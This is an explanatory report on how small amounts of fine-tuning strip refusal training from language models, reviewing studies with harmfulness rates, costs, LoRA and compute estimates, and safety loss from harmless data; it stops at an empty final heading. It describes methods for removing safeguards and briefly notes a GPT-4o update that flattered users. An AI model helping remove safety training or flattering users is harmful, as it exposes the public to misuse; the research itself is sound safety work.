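# How Small Amounts of Fine-Tuning Remove Safety Training, and What Proof of That Training Is Worth

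## Safety training, fine-tuning and who can change a model

In safety training, a developer teaches a large language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or building a weapon. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Businesses routinely use it to adapt a general model to their own work, but it can also undo safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that ten harmful examples were enough to make a widely used model answer most harmful test requests, and that ordinary harmless data did some of the same damage. The finding matters most for models that developers give away, because anyone can fine-tune them.

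### How a model learns to refuse

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Given some text, the procedure computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again. The weights fit in a file that one person can store and copy. OpenAI released two models for download in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 61 gigabytes and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

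Most of what a model's weights encode comes from pretraining. The developer runs the model on an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b used trillions of tokens and took 2.1 million processor-hours. To predict text about chemistry well, a model has to learn some chemistry, and the same goes for programming, law and the phrasing of scam emails.

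A pretrained model can predict text well without being a good assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, since web pages often list several in a row. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem in its GPT-3 model with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, to make GPT-3 produce answers that the reward model rated highly. The effect was large for so little data. Contractors preferred the answers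 of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta did this for its chat models. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe behaviour, then wrote the safe answer the model should give. After a few thousand such examples, the model was already writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator, so the team switched to feedback. Annotators compared several of the model's answers to a hostile prompt and picked the safest, and the team trained a safety reward model on their choices. The team also put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of hostile prompts, collected the better answers, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. Before the feedback stage, the model responded to a request for a scam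 email asking for 10,000 dollars by writing a plea from a stranded traveller who had been robbed of wallet and phone. After that stage, it declined and explained that such emails are unethical and possibly illegal.

Refusal here means declining of this kind, and it is the behaviour that most experiments on the subject measure. A model can be trained to refuse with surprisingly few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained small models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 100 to 2,000 examples of safe answers to harmful ones. Without any safety examples, a model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers reviewed by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made the models substantially less harmful and barely changed their scores on general benchmarks (on one reading test, 77.2% correct without safety examples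 and 77.1% with 2,000). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb that if refusals make up about 5% of the examples, the model will often answer safely on about 95% of toxic prompts.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. With 2,000 safety examples in its training, Bianchi and colleagues' model refused more than half of a set of harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as where one can shoot a photo. The problem was milder in Meta's models, which wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, though far more of a set designed to be borderline.

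Developers have since tried other forms of safety training. OpenAI's researchers argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that refusal training is brittle because it teaches a model to judge the intent behind a request, which a user can disguise. They train on the safety of the answer instead. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods on three models: training on plain example answers, on examples that include reasoning about why a request is or is not safe, and on preferences between answers. The choice of method changed how the models compute refusal internally. No method achieved all three desired results: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits.

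### Refusal, missing knowledge and outside filters

A user who asks for something dangerous and gets no useful answer cannot tell whether the model learned to refuse, the model does not know the answer, or a separate program blocked the exchange. People often call all three "safeguards", but they respond very differently when someone changes the model.

Training a model to refuse requests leaves most of its knowledge in place. Models acquire most of what they know in pretraining, and researchers have found it hard to remove afterwards, according to the survey of evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Jain and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin change, which they called a "wrapper", over abilities that persist underneath, and that a little further training on a suitable task brings those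 abilities back.

A developer who wants a model to lack dangerous knowledge has to intervene earlier, during pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents containing certain biological terms, about 8% of the pretraining data, and trained models of 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models did poorly on test questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making bioweapons, showed no measurable loss in other abilities, and resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. They could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or a search tool retrieved. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science and does little for simpler dispositions such as toxicity. It is also hard to see which documents a developer could remove to stop a model from writing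 fraudulent emails without damaging its ability to write emails at all.

Outside filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check prompts and answers and block those they classify as harmful. They can be very effective while the developer runs the service. But they are not part of the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out.

For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biological knowledge, then trained the models to refuse harmful requests. It left system-level protections, like those around its own products, to whoever deploys the models. Filtering data does not guarantee that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which researchers applied one form of filtering to gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

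### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and a dataset of prompts with the answers that the trainer wants. Qi and colleagues write the objective as

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

*m* is the number of training examples, and *i* is the index of each one. For each example, *s* is the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator gives the model), *u* is the user's message and *a* is the target answer. θ is all the model's weights at the start, and Δθ is the change to them. *p*(…) is the probability that the model with its changed weights would produce exactly the target answer after reading that system prompt and message. It is the product of the probabilities of each token in the answer, given the tokens before it. "Argmin" means the change Δθ that makes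 the sum as small as possible.

Because of the minus sign, an example adds less to the sum when the model gives its target answer a higher probability. A probability of 1 in 100 adds about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and a probability of 9 in 10 adds about 0.1. Minimising the sum is therefore the same as maximising the log-likelihood of the target answers.

Developers use the same formula to teach refusal from example answers, with a dataset that mixes ordinary prompts with toxic prompts and their refusals. Teaching a model to refuse and teaching it to comply are the same operation with different target answers. The formula counts only the examples in the dataset and has no term that rewards the model for staying the same on other requests, so earlier behaviour survives only as far as the new training happens not to change it.

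Software finds a good Δθ by making many small adjustments to the weights. Each adjustment, called a gradient step, moves the weights in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on a batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the dataset. Bianchi and colleagues used about 20,000 examples in batches of 128, so an epoch took roughly 156 steps, and they trained for four epochs.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small add-on. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can alter every entry in a matrix W₀. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues replace W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one, and train only B and A. A matrix with 12,288 rows and columns has about 151 million entries; if B is two columns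 wide and A two rows high, they have about 49,000 between them. Hu and colleagues found that a width of one or two can be enough even at that size. For GPT-3 their add-on took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model, and in their tests LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning. Anyone who has the original weights can permanently add BA to them, and the resulting model runs exactly as fast as the original.

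### Who can change the weights

What a person can do to a model's safety training depends on what the provider hands over, and three situations cover nearly all cases.

With **prompt access**, users send text and get text back while the provider keeps the weights on its own machines, as with most commercial chatbots. Users sometimes find wording that gets past the model's refusals, called a jailbreak, but this doesn't change the weights. The provider can also filter text, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace the model. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

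With **fine-tuning access**, a customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains a private version of the model on it. The provider runs the training on its own systems and keeps the weights, so the customer can only send prompts to the new model. The provider can therefore inspect the data, control the training and test the result. Google sells this for its Gemini models, and Google Cloud's guide, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, suggests it for tasks such as classification, summarisation and chat. OpenAI is winding down its self-service version. It closed the service in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

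Someone with **weight access** has the model file itself, because the developer published or sold it or because somebody stole it. They can run the model without filters, fine-tune it on anything and pass copies on. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Such models are useful because outside researchers can study them and companies can adapt them to their own data on machines they control, often at lower cost, which Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) gives as the reason for growing demand. Inkling, the model in that story, is available both as a download and through the company's own fine-tuning service, so the service's checks apply only to customers who choose to use it.

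Developers also have no reliable way to recall a model's weights once they publish them. By Casper and colleagues' count, gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune them past their refusals and that it would have no way to add protections or withdraw access. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make them harder to remove.

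A developer might still offer an attestation as evidence of its care. An attestation is a signed statement, which others can check, that a certain computation produced a certain file. It could establish that safety training took place. How much further training does it take to undo the safety training, and how much harder can any protection make this? How useful is the attestation to someone who receives the model after others have had the chance to change it?

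## What a few harmful training examples do

In the autumn of 2023, four research groups measured how much further training it takes to undo a model's safety training. Each group fine-tuned safety-trained models on a small set of harmful requests paired with answers that complied with them, then tested the models on new harmful requests. All four groups removed most of the refusals, and none spent more than 250 dollars.

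### Ten, fifty and a hundred examples

The study with the smallest training sets came out in October 2023. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama-2-7b-Chat is the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, with 7 billion weights. The researchers had those weights and trained the model themselves using Meta's published recipe. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not release its weights, so the researchers uploaded their examples to the company's fine-tuning service, where the only setting customers could choose was the number of epochs.

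The researchers trained each model for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, which they took from an existing research collection and checked by hand. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories based on the prohibited uses in Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. The categories included malware, fraud, physical harm, privacy violations and tailored financial advice. The researchers left out some prohibited uses, such as medical diagnosis, because the original models already complied with most of those requests. No training example appeared in the test.

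GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, scored each answer from 1 to 5, using the usage policy, the request and a scoring guide. A score of 1 means the tested model declined or steered the conversation elsewhere. A 3 means it engaged with the request without proper caution, though the content was not glaringly inappropriate. A 5 means it did exactly what the user wanted and clearly broke the policy. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so an answer that breaks the policy but only partly serves the user does not count.

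| Harmfulness rate | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

After fine-tuning on ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied fully with 293 of the 330 requests, up from 6, and Llama complied fully with 165, up from 1. Llama's compliance levelled off at about 50 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with six fewer requests after 50 examples than after ten, which is probably noise. The researchers used the same standing instructions before and after fine-tuning, so the training must have caused the rise. Training on ten examples took five gradient steps for Llama and cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

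To check GPT-4's reliability as a judge, four authors scored 400 answers themselves and compared their scores with GPT-4's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54, or moderate, on the five-point scale and 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful. GPT-4 is therefore better at telling whether an answer is harmful than at grading how harmful it is. This could affect the harmfulness rate, which depends on the top grade, but an error of a few percentage points either way would matter little next to a rise from 1.8% to 88.8%.

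Simpler measures had worse problems. One common method counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a phrase typical of refusals. When asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, one model wrote an article concluding that there is no such link, and this method counted it as harmful. It also counted instructions for attacking a website as harmless because they ended with a remark that such attacks are illegal. Standard toxicity filters missed nearly all the harmful answers, since a guide to fraud need not contain offensive words. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 10% of the answers from the GPT-3.5 Turbo model trained on ten examples.

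Qi and colleagues did not publish their own test requests, but they also tested the models on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, so that others could check the result. With 100 training examples, the success rate on AdvBench rose from 0.4% to 85.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to 95.6% for Llama. In other experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary harmless datasets caused smaller rises, and mixing examples of refusal into the training data limited the damage but did not restore the original level of safety.

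### Other developers, larger models

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect more broadly, on eight open-weight models from five organisations, including Meta's Llama 2, the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon and the Chinese models Baichuan 2 and InternLM. They trained each model on 100 harmful examples, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. They then asked each model 200 sensitive questions and counted how many it answered instead of refusing, screening the answers by rule and checking the rest by hand. Before the training, the models answered between 0% and 25.5% of the questions. Afterwards, they all answered between 98.0% and 99.5%.

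The developers of these models had used very different amounts of safety training, ranging from 70,000 to 200,000 examples where Yang and colleagues knew the figure, but the amount made no visible difference to the outcome. On the 13-billion-weight Llama, 50 harmful examples produced a rate of 93.0%, 100 produced 99.5%, and 500 produced 100%. Two annotators rated the severity of the 100-example model's answers and put 76% of them in the highest of five grades.

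All of these models were fairly small. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight version, which was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They used the cheaper LoRA method and spent less than 200 dollars on one rented processor and on making the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%), while the modified model refused 5. On AdvBench, the modified model refused 5 of 520.

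Lermen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a simple jailbreak. The unmodified Llama 2 chat models still refused 35% to 55% of the time under the jailbreak, so fine-tuning was much more thorough. They did not publish the modified weights, the dataset or their exact method. They note that Meta described its safety training for Llama 2 at length without discussing the possibility that users would fine-tune it away.

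*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 340 examples were enough to remove these protections from GPT-4, then the most capable model available, even though OpenAI ran the fine-tuning itself. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) OpenAI had given the group, from the University of Illinois and Stanford, access to fine-tuning as part of a joint effort to find weaknesses. Of 59 test prompts that broke OpenAI's terms, the original GPT-4 answered 4, mostly borderline ones such as a request for an article promoting gambling. The fine-tuned model answered 56, or 94.9%. After the group reported this, OpenAI began filtering some harmful inputs, but the training examples still passed its checks when the paper appeared.

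The percentages in these studies measure different things. Zhan and colleagues counted answers that complied but also tried to dissuade the user, which would not earn a 5 from Qi and colleagues' judge. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, so a useless answer that wasn't a refusal would count as a success for the fine-tuning. The figures of 94.9% for GPT-4 and 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore don't show that GPT-4 was easier to change. Still, the change was large on every measure.

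### Requests unlike the training examples

Fine-tuning a model on ten harmful requests and answers is dangerous because the model also starts answering harmful requests that were not in the training data, using knowledge the trainer may not have. If it learned only to repeat the ten answers, fine-tuning would be a minor worry, because the trainer had to supply those answers in the first place.

Qi and colleagues' test is only partial evidence of this, because some of their test requests came from the same research collection as their training examples and probably resembled them in style. Yang and colleagues set a harder test by keeping three categories (illegal activity, hate speech and malware) out of the training data and drawing all 200 test questions from those categories. The models therefore reached rates of 98% and above on subjects that their harmful training examples did not cover.

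The effect also carried over to other languages. Yang and colleagues trained only in English, then translated the test questions into Chinese and French. The two models they tested this way answered between 7.0% and 19.5% of the translated questions before the training and between 88.0% and 98.5% after it. Training on single exchanges also affected longer conversations, and in 28 of 30 cases the model was still giving unsafe answers on the second turn.

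Compliance spread well beyond the training examples, but less completely as requests became more dangerous or less like those examples. Lermen and colleagues had no copyright examples in their training data, and their figures imply that the modified model refused about 12 of 103 copyright questions, a much higher share than in the categories it had trained on. Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 harder prompts on subjects such as malware and weapons. Their fine-tuned GPT-4 answered 10 directly and the other 6 only after further conversation, while the original GPT-4 still refused those 6 after further conversation.

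*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the October study's research team, says the training seems to remove the guardrails broadly and expose undesirable behaviour that was already there, rather than add new behaviour. This fits with safety training leaving most of a model's knowledge in place. Five gradient steps on ten examples could hardly teach a model to write malware, so the ability must have come from earlier training. If the guardrails are removed broadly, a provider also cannot protect one subject simply by keeping it out of customers' training data.

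### What the models could still do

Removing refusals would be of little use to a criminal if it also ruined the model's general ability, so all four groups tested for this. They found small losses or none.

The harmful examples changed whether the models would answer but had little effect on how well they answered. Yang and colleagues ran six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading. The average score changed by one point or less for seven of their eight models and rose by 2.6 points for the eighth. On a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, Lermen and colleagues' 70-billion-weight model went from 62% to 63%, and Zhan and colleagues' GPT-4 went from 82.0% to 81.3%. GPT-4's largest drop on any of five benchmarks was three points. The fine-tuned GPT-4 remained close to the original and far ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though a weaker model had written its training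 answers.

Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were more mixed. After 100 harmful examples, its score on a ten-point test of conversation and reasoning fell from 8.00 to 7.46, still above the largest Llama 2 chat model's 6.86. On legal tasks, it did worse on yes-or-no questions but better on some that required free-text answers. When asked for ten court cases on fair use in copyright law, the fine-tuned model cited real ones, while the original made up hypothetical ones. Qi and colleagues do not explain the gain, and a handful of legal tasks is too little evidence to show that safety training had been holding the model back.

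These benchmarks of ordinary work show that the models still function, but a good score in school mathematics is no evidence that a model's instructions for something dangerous are correct. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not measure how much harm an answer could do, so tailored financial advice and working malware can both score 5. Lermen and colleagues thought the potential for misusing the models of the time was limited, and worried more about what later models could be used for after the same procedure.

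### The cost in computing

Fine-tuning of this kind is cheap because it involves so few tokens. A standard estimate of the computing that training takes is

$$C = 6 \times N \times T$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations (single additions or multiplications), *N* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of tokens that the model processes during training. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, sets out where the 6 comes from. Running the model forward on one token takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, which makes 2. Tracing the error back through the model's layers takes another 2, and working out how each weight should change takes 2 more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, used the same count. It ignored the extra work of attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, because this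 is typically less than 10% of the total.

The formula applies to fine-tuning as well as pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses it for both, taking *T* in fine-tuning to be the number of examples times their length times the number of passes through them. Suppose that someone trains all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model on ten examples of 500 tokens each, in five passes. *T* is then 10 × 500 × 5, or 25,000 tokens, and

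$$C_{\text{fine-tuning}} = 6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.5 \times 10^{4}) \approx 10^{15}$$

Meta pretrained its Llama 2 model of that size on 2 trillion tokens, so

$$C_{\text{pretraining}} = 6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8 \times 10^{22}$$

Pretraining took about 80 million times as much computing as the fine-tuning. The factor of 6 and the number of weights cancel out, so the ratio is 2 trillion tokens to 25,000, and it would be the same for a larger model pretrained on the same text.

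The length of 500 tokens is an assumption, but it can be checked against the cost of the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* gave a price of 0.8 cents per 1,000 training tokens, so five passes over ten 500-token examples, or 25,000 tokens, would have cost 20 cents. Qi and colleagues paid less than that for the same number of examples and passes, so their examples must have averaged under 500 tokens. Even with examples ten times as long and twice as many passes, pretraining would still take four million times as much computation. LoRA would reduce the computation for fine-tuning by up to about a third, since it does not need to calculate changes to the original weights.

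*Llama 2* reports that pretraining the 7-billion-weight model took 184,320 processor-hours. One eighty-millionth of that is about 8 seconds on one processor. A real job would take longer, because small jobs use the hardware less efficiently and the software has to load the model first.

The comparison with pretraining shows how much a person who modifies a model benefits from the abilities Meta had already trained into it. It is weaker evidence of how strong the safety training was. The number of examples is a better guide to that. Meta used about 100,000 safety examples in the feedback stage of Llama 2's training, 10,000 times as many as the ten that undid half of the safety training's effect on the smallest model.

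With computing this cheap, most of the expense is in preparing the examples. Zhan and colleagues estimated that writing the harmful requests would cost 135 of their 245 dollars, and the training itself about 63. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, still cite costs of a few hundred dollars in arguing that testing a published model reveals little about its derivatives, the models that others make by changing its weights. The training has become cheaper since 2023. *Badllama 3* (2024) put the cost of removing the safety training from Meta's next 70-billion-weight model at under 2.50 dollars, for 45 minutes on one processor. That figure covers only the processor time, whereas Lermen and colleagues' 200 dollars also paid for the data.

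## Loss of safety after training on harmless data

Most people who fine-tune a model do not want to make it dangerous. A company might train one only on harmless data, such as its past customer-service answers or worked mathematics problems, and the model can still become less safe. Researchers have seen this many times, but they disagree about how large the loss is and whether to blame the data, careless training or unreliable tests.

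### Ordinary instruction data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same two models on harmless data and tested them with the same 330 harmful requests. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and left out the safety-related examples. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images, after connecting the model to software that turns images into numbers it can process. Every run made one pass through the data, and the Llama runs followed Meta's recommended settings.

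| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied fully with 105 of the 330 requests, up from 18. The starting rates differ between datasets because each came with its own system prompt. Ten harmful examples did much more damage than these thousands of harmless ones, but someone who trains on harmless data has no particular reason to check for damage.

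Higher learning rates and smaller batches than Meta recommends generally led to more harmful answers. The learning rate controls how far each gradient step moves the weights, and larger, less stable steps may carry the model further from where its safety training left it. Extra passes through the data did not always make the answers more harmful. Qi and colleagues suspect that an overtrained model gets worse at answering anything, including harmful requests.

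In every harmless-data run, the models also lost more safety on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other subjects. The safety training may have covered those four subjects less well, or the difference may come from the pretraining text. Either way, a safety check that left them out would understate the loss.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same loss of safety in models that take sound as input.

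### Which harmless examples do the most damage

Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety training far more than others. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) measured how closely harmless examples resembled a few harmful ones. One measure compared the model's representations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a text, and the other compared gradients, the directions in which training on each example would push the weights. If two examples push in similar directions, a training step on one also makes the model more likely to produce the other's answer. Training on a harmless example could therefore make the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests.

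The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it on AdvBench's harmful instructions, averaging over five runs. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the model gave fully harmful answers to 13.0% of the instructions. After the 100 whose representations most resembled those of harmful examples, it did so for 71.0%, slightly more than after 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). The rate was 66.5% after the 100 examples that the gradient measure ranked highest and 3.8% after the 100 it ranked lowest. The examples that most damaged this model's safety also did more damage than random examples to three other models, although the difference was smaller (49.3% against 34.2% for Google's Gemma).

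Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics. A random sample of Alpaca's list questions produced a rate of 39.4%, and a random sample of its mathematics questions produced 56.3%. Format itself seems to matter, since the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5% when the answers in one random sample were put in list form. Luxi He and colleagues suggest that safety training may act mostly on the first few words of an answer, so a model trained to begin with "1." becomes less likely to begin with an apology.

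Training a model on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, raised its accuracy only from 18.4% to 21.0% but increased its harmful-answer rate from zero to 41.0%. On this dataset, the representation measure's ranking was backwards. Training on the examples ranked most similar to harmful ones led to a harmful-answer rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for those ranked least similar. The gradient measure worked better, so similarity to harmful data explains part of the damage, but only under some definitions of similarity.

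Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute even that in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They found that random examples, examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, and examples with little conflict all did comparable damage. In one model, 100 harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers from almost zero to 85.7%. Guo and colleagues conclude that such conflict can be enough to cause the loss but is not necessary for it, and they look for the cause inside the model instead. The two results may be compatible, because He and colleagues started from Meta's heavily safety-trained model, whereas Guo and colleagues did the safety training themselves. If that training was easier to undo, the choice of examples would have made little difference, because almost any 100 would have undone it.

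Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had a small Llama model write new answers to the questions from Alpaca and Dolly. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers reduced its safety far less than fine-tuning it on the original answers. The loss of safety therefore depends on the training answers differing from what the model would have written anyway, and not only on the process of fine-tuning.

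Harmless data could affect safety differently depending on whether it teaches a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, point out that harmful fine-tuning does this, and that harmless data can too. Bianchi and colleagues found that safety-trained models refuse some harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Teaching a model to answer those questions is an improvement in itself. Wang and colleagues tested whether the change carries over to harmful requests by fine-tuning models on harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse, each paired with a harmless answer.

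The change carried over only when the model had initially refused a large share of the training requests and those requests shared no superficial pattern that let it learn a narrow exception. Two of the datasets differed almost only in whether they had such a pattern. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 94% of the requests in one and 91% in the other. It answered 5% of AdvBench without a refusal phrase after training on the dataset with an obvious pattern, and 69% after training on the one without. A third dataset had no obvious pattern either, but the model had initially refused only 33% of its requests, and the figure after training was 11%. Each result comes from a single run, so only the large gaps are informative.

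In the main experiment, on three models, a judge scored the answers to AdvBench on a five-point scale like Qi and colleagues'. The averages were between 2.08 and 2.82 after this kind of training, compared with 4.59 to 4.74 after training on openly harmful data, so the effect carried over to harmful requests only partly. An automatic content check flagged none of the training examples, because the requests and answers were harmless. A developer who fine-tunes a model to answer harmless questions more readily could therefore weaken its refusal of harmful ones without doing anything that looks wrong.

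### How much of the loss is avoidable

The same experiment included plain Alpaca data as a comparison, which had almost no effect. The three models' average scores on AdvBench were between 1.00 and 1.13, close to the score for a clear refusal every time. Qi and colleagues had found that training on Alpaca raised Llama 2's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%. Wang and colleagues used newer models, 1,000 examples and a cleaned version of the dataset, any of which could explain the difference.

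Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute most of the loss to poor training choices. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and how many batches they combined into each step. With ordinary settings, the model answered 83 of AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions without a refusal phrase. With the best settings, it answered 24 and did better on a general test of following instructions. On Alpaca, the best settings cut the number from 96 to 42. Harmless data doesn't always weaken a model, even with ordinary settings. After training on a third dataset, Orca, the model answered none of the harmful instructions with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000.

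These results show that much of the loss is avoidable, but they are weaker evidence that users will avoid it. Qi and colleagues' Llama runs already followed Meta's own guide, and customers of OpenAI's service could choose only the number of passes through the training data. Kim and colleagues concede that finding good settings takes a lot of costly trial and error. On two other small models, the best settings cut the rate of unsafe answers from 63.5% to 13.3% (Qwen2.5-3B) and from 49.0% to 18.3% (Phi-3), but both rates remained well above the Llama model's 4.6%.

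Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety researchers should choose the training settings that make a model best at its task, as someone adapting a model for work normally would. They say results from arbitrary settings cannot be compared and may describe models that nobody would use. The team at Canada's National Research Council trained four models of roughly 1 to 8 billion weights on Alpaca and on four tasks with checkable answers: school mathematics, two sets of science questions and yes-or-no questions about a passage. They tried four LoRA configurations, made five passes through the data and tested the models on 1,840 harmful questions after each pass.

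Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes, then less common, while accuracy kept improving. By the last pass, when accuracy was usually highest, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as they had been at the start, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. The version of the larger Llama model that was most accurate on school mathematics got 68.5% of answers correct, up from 45.9%, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. The 4-billion-weight Qwen model was unusually unsafe at the start, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. An experiment that stops after one pass could therefore measure a model when it is least safe. The authors do not know why safety recovers.

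They also found that some of the apparent harm was a scoring error. After training on multiple-choice questions, one Qwen model answered even harmful requests with little more than a single letter. The classifier marked many of these answers as unsafe, giving a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, but the model had lost the ability to write a sensible reply. The conclusion could also depend on the test. After training on mathematics, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

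The same institute's 2025 study had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of two models and two datasets, and that it stayed high or kept rising with further training. Chance also affected the results, with scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 across five runs of one model that differed only in their random starting numbers. The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The 2025 score was the share of requests that a model fulfilled, while the main 2026 score was the share of answers that a classifier labeled harmful. A model can start answering questions it used to refuse and still give fairly harmless answers. When the 2026 team used both measures on the smallest Llama model, trained on Alpaca, the share of requests it fulfilled rose over the five passes while the share of harmful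 answers fell.

The dispute is mainly about modest changes in small models, and it does little to weaken the findings on harmful training examples. For harmless data, nobody can reliably predict from the dataset alone how much safety a model will lose, so whoever does the fine-tuning has to test the finished model in the form people will use.

### Models that people have shared

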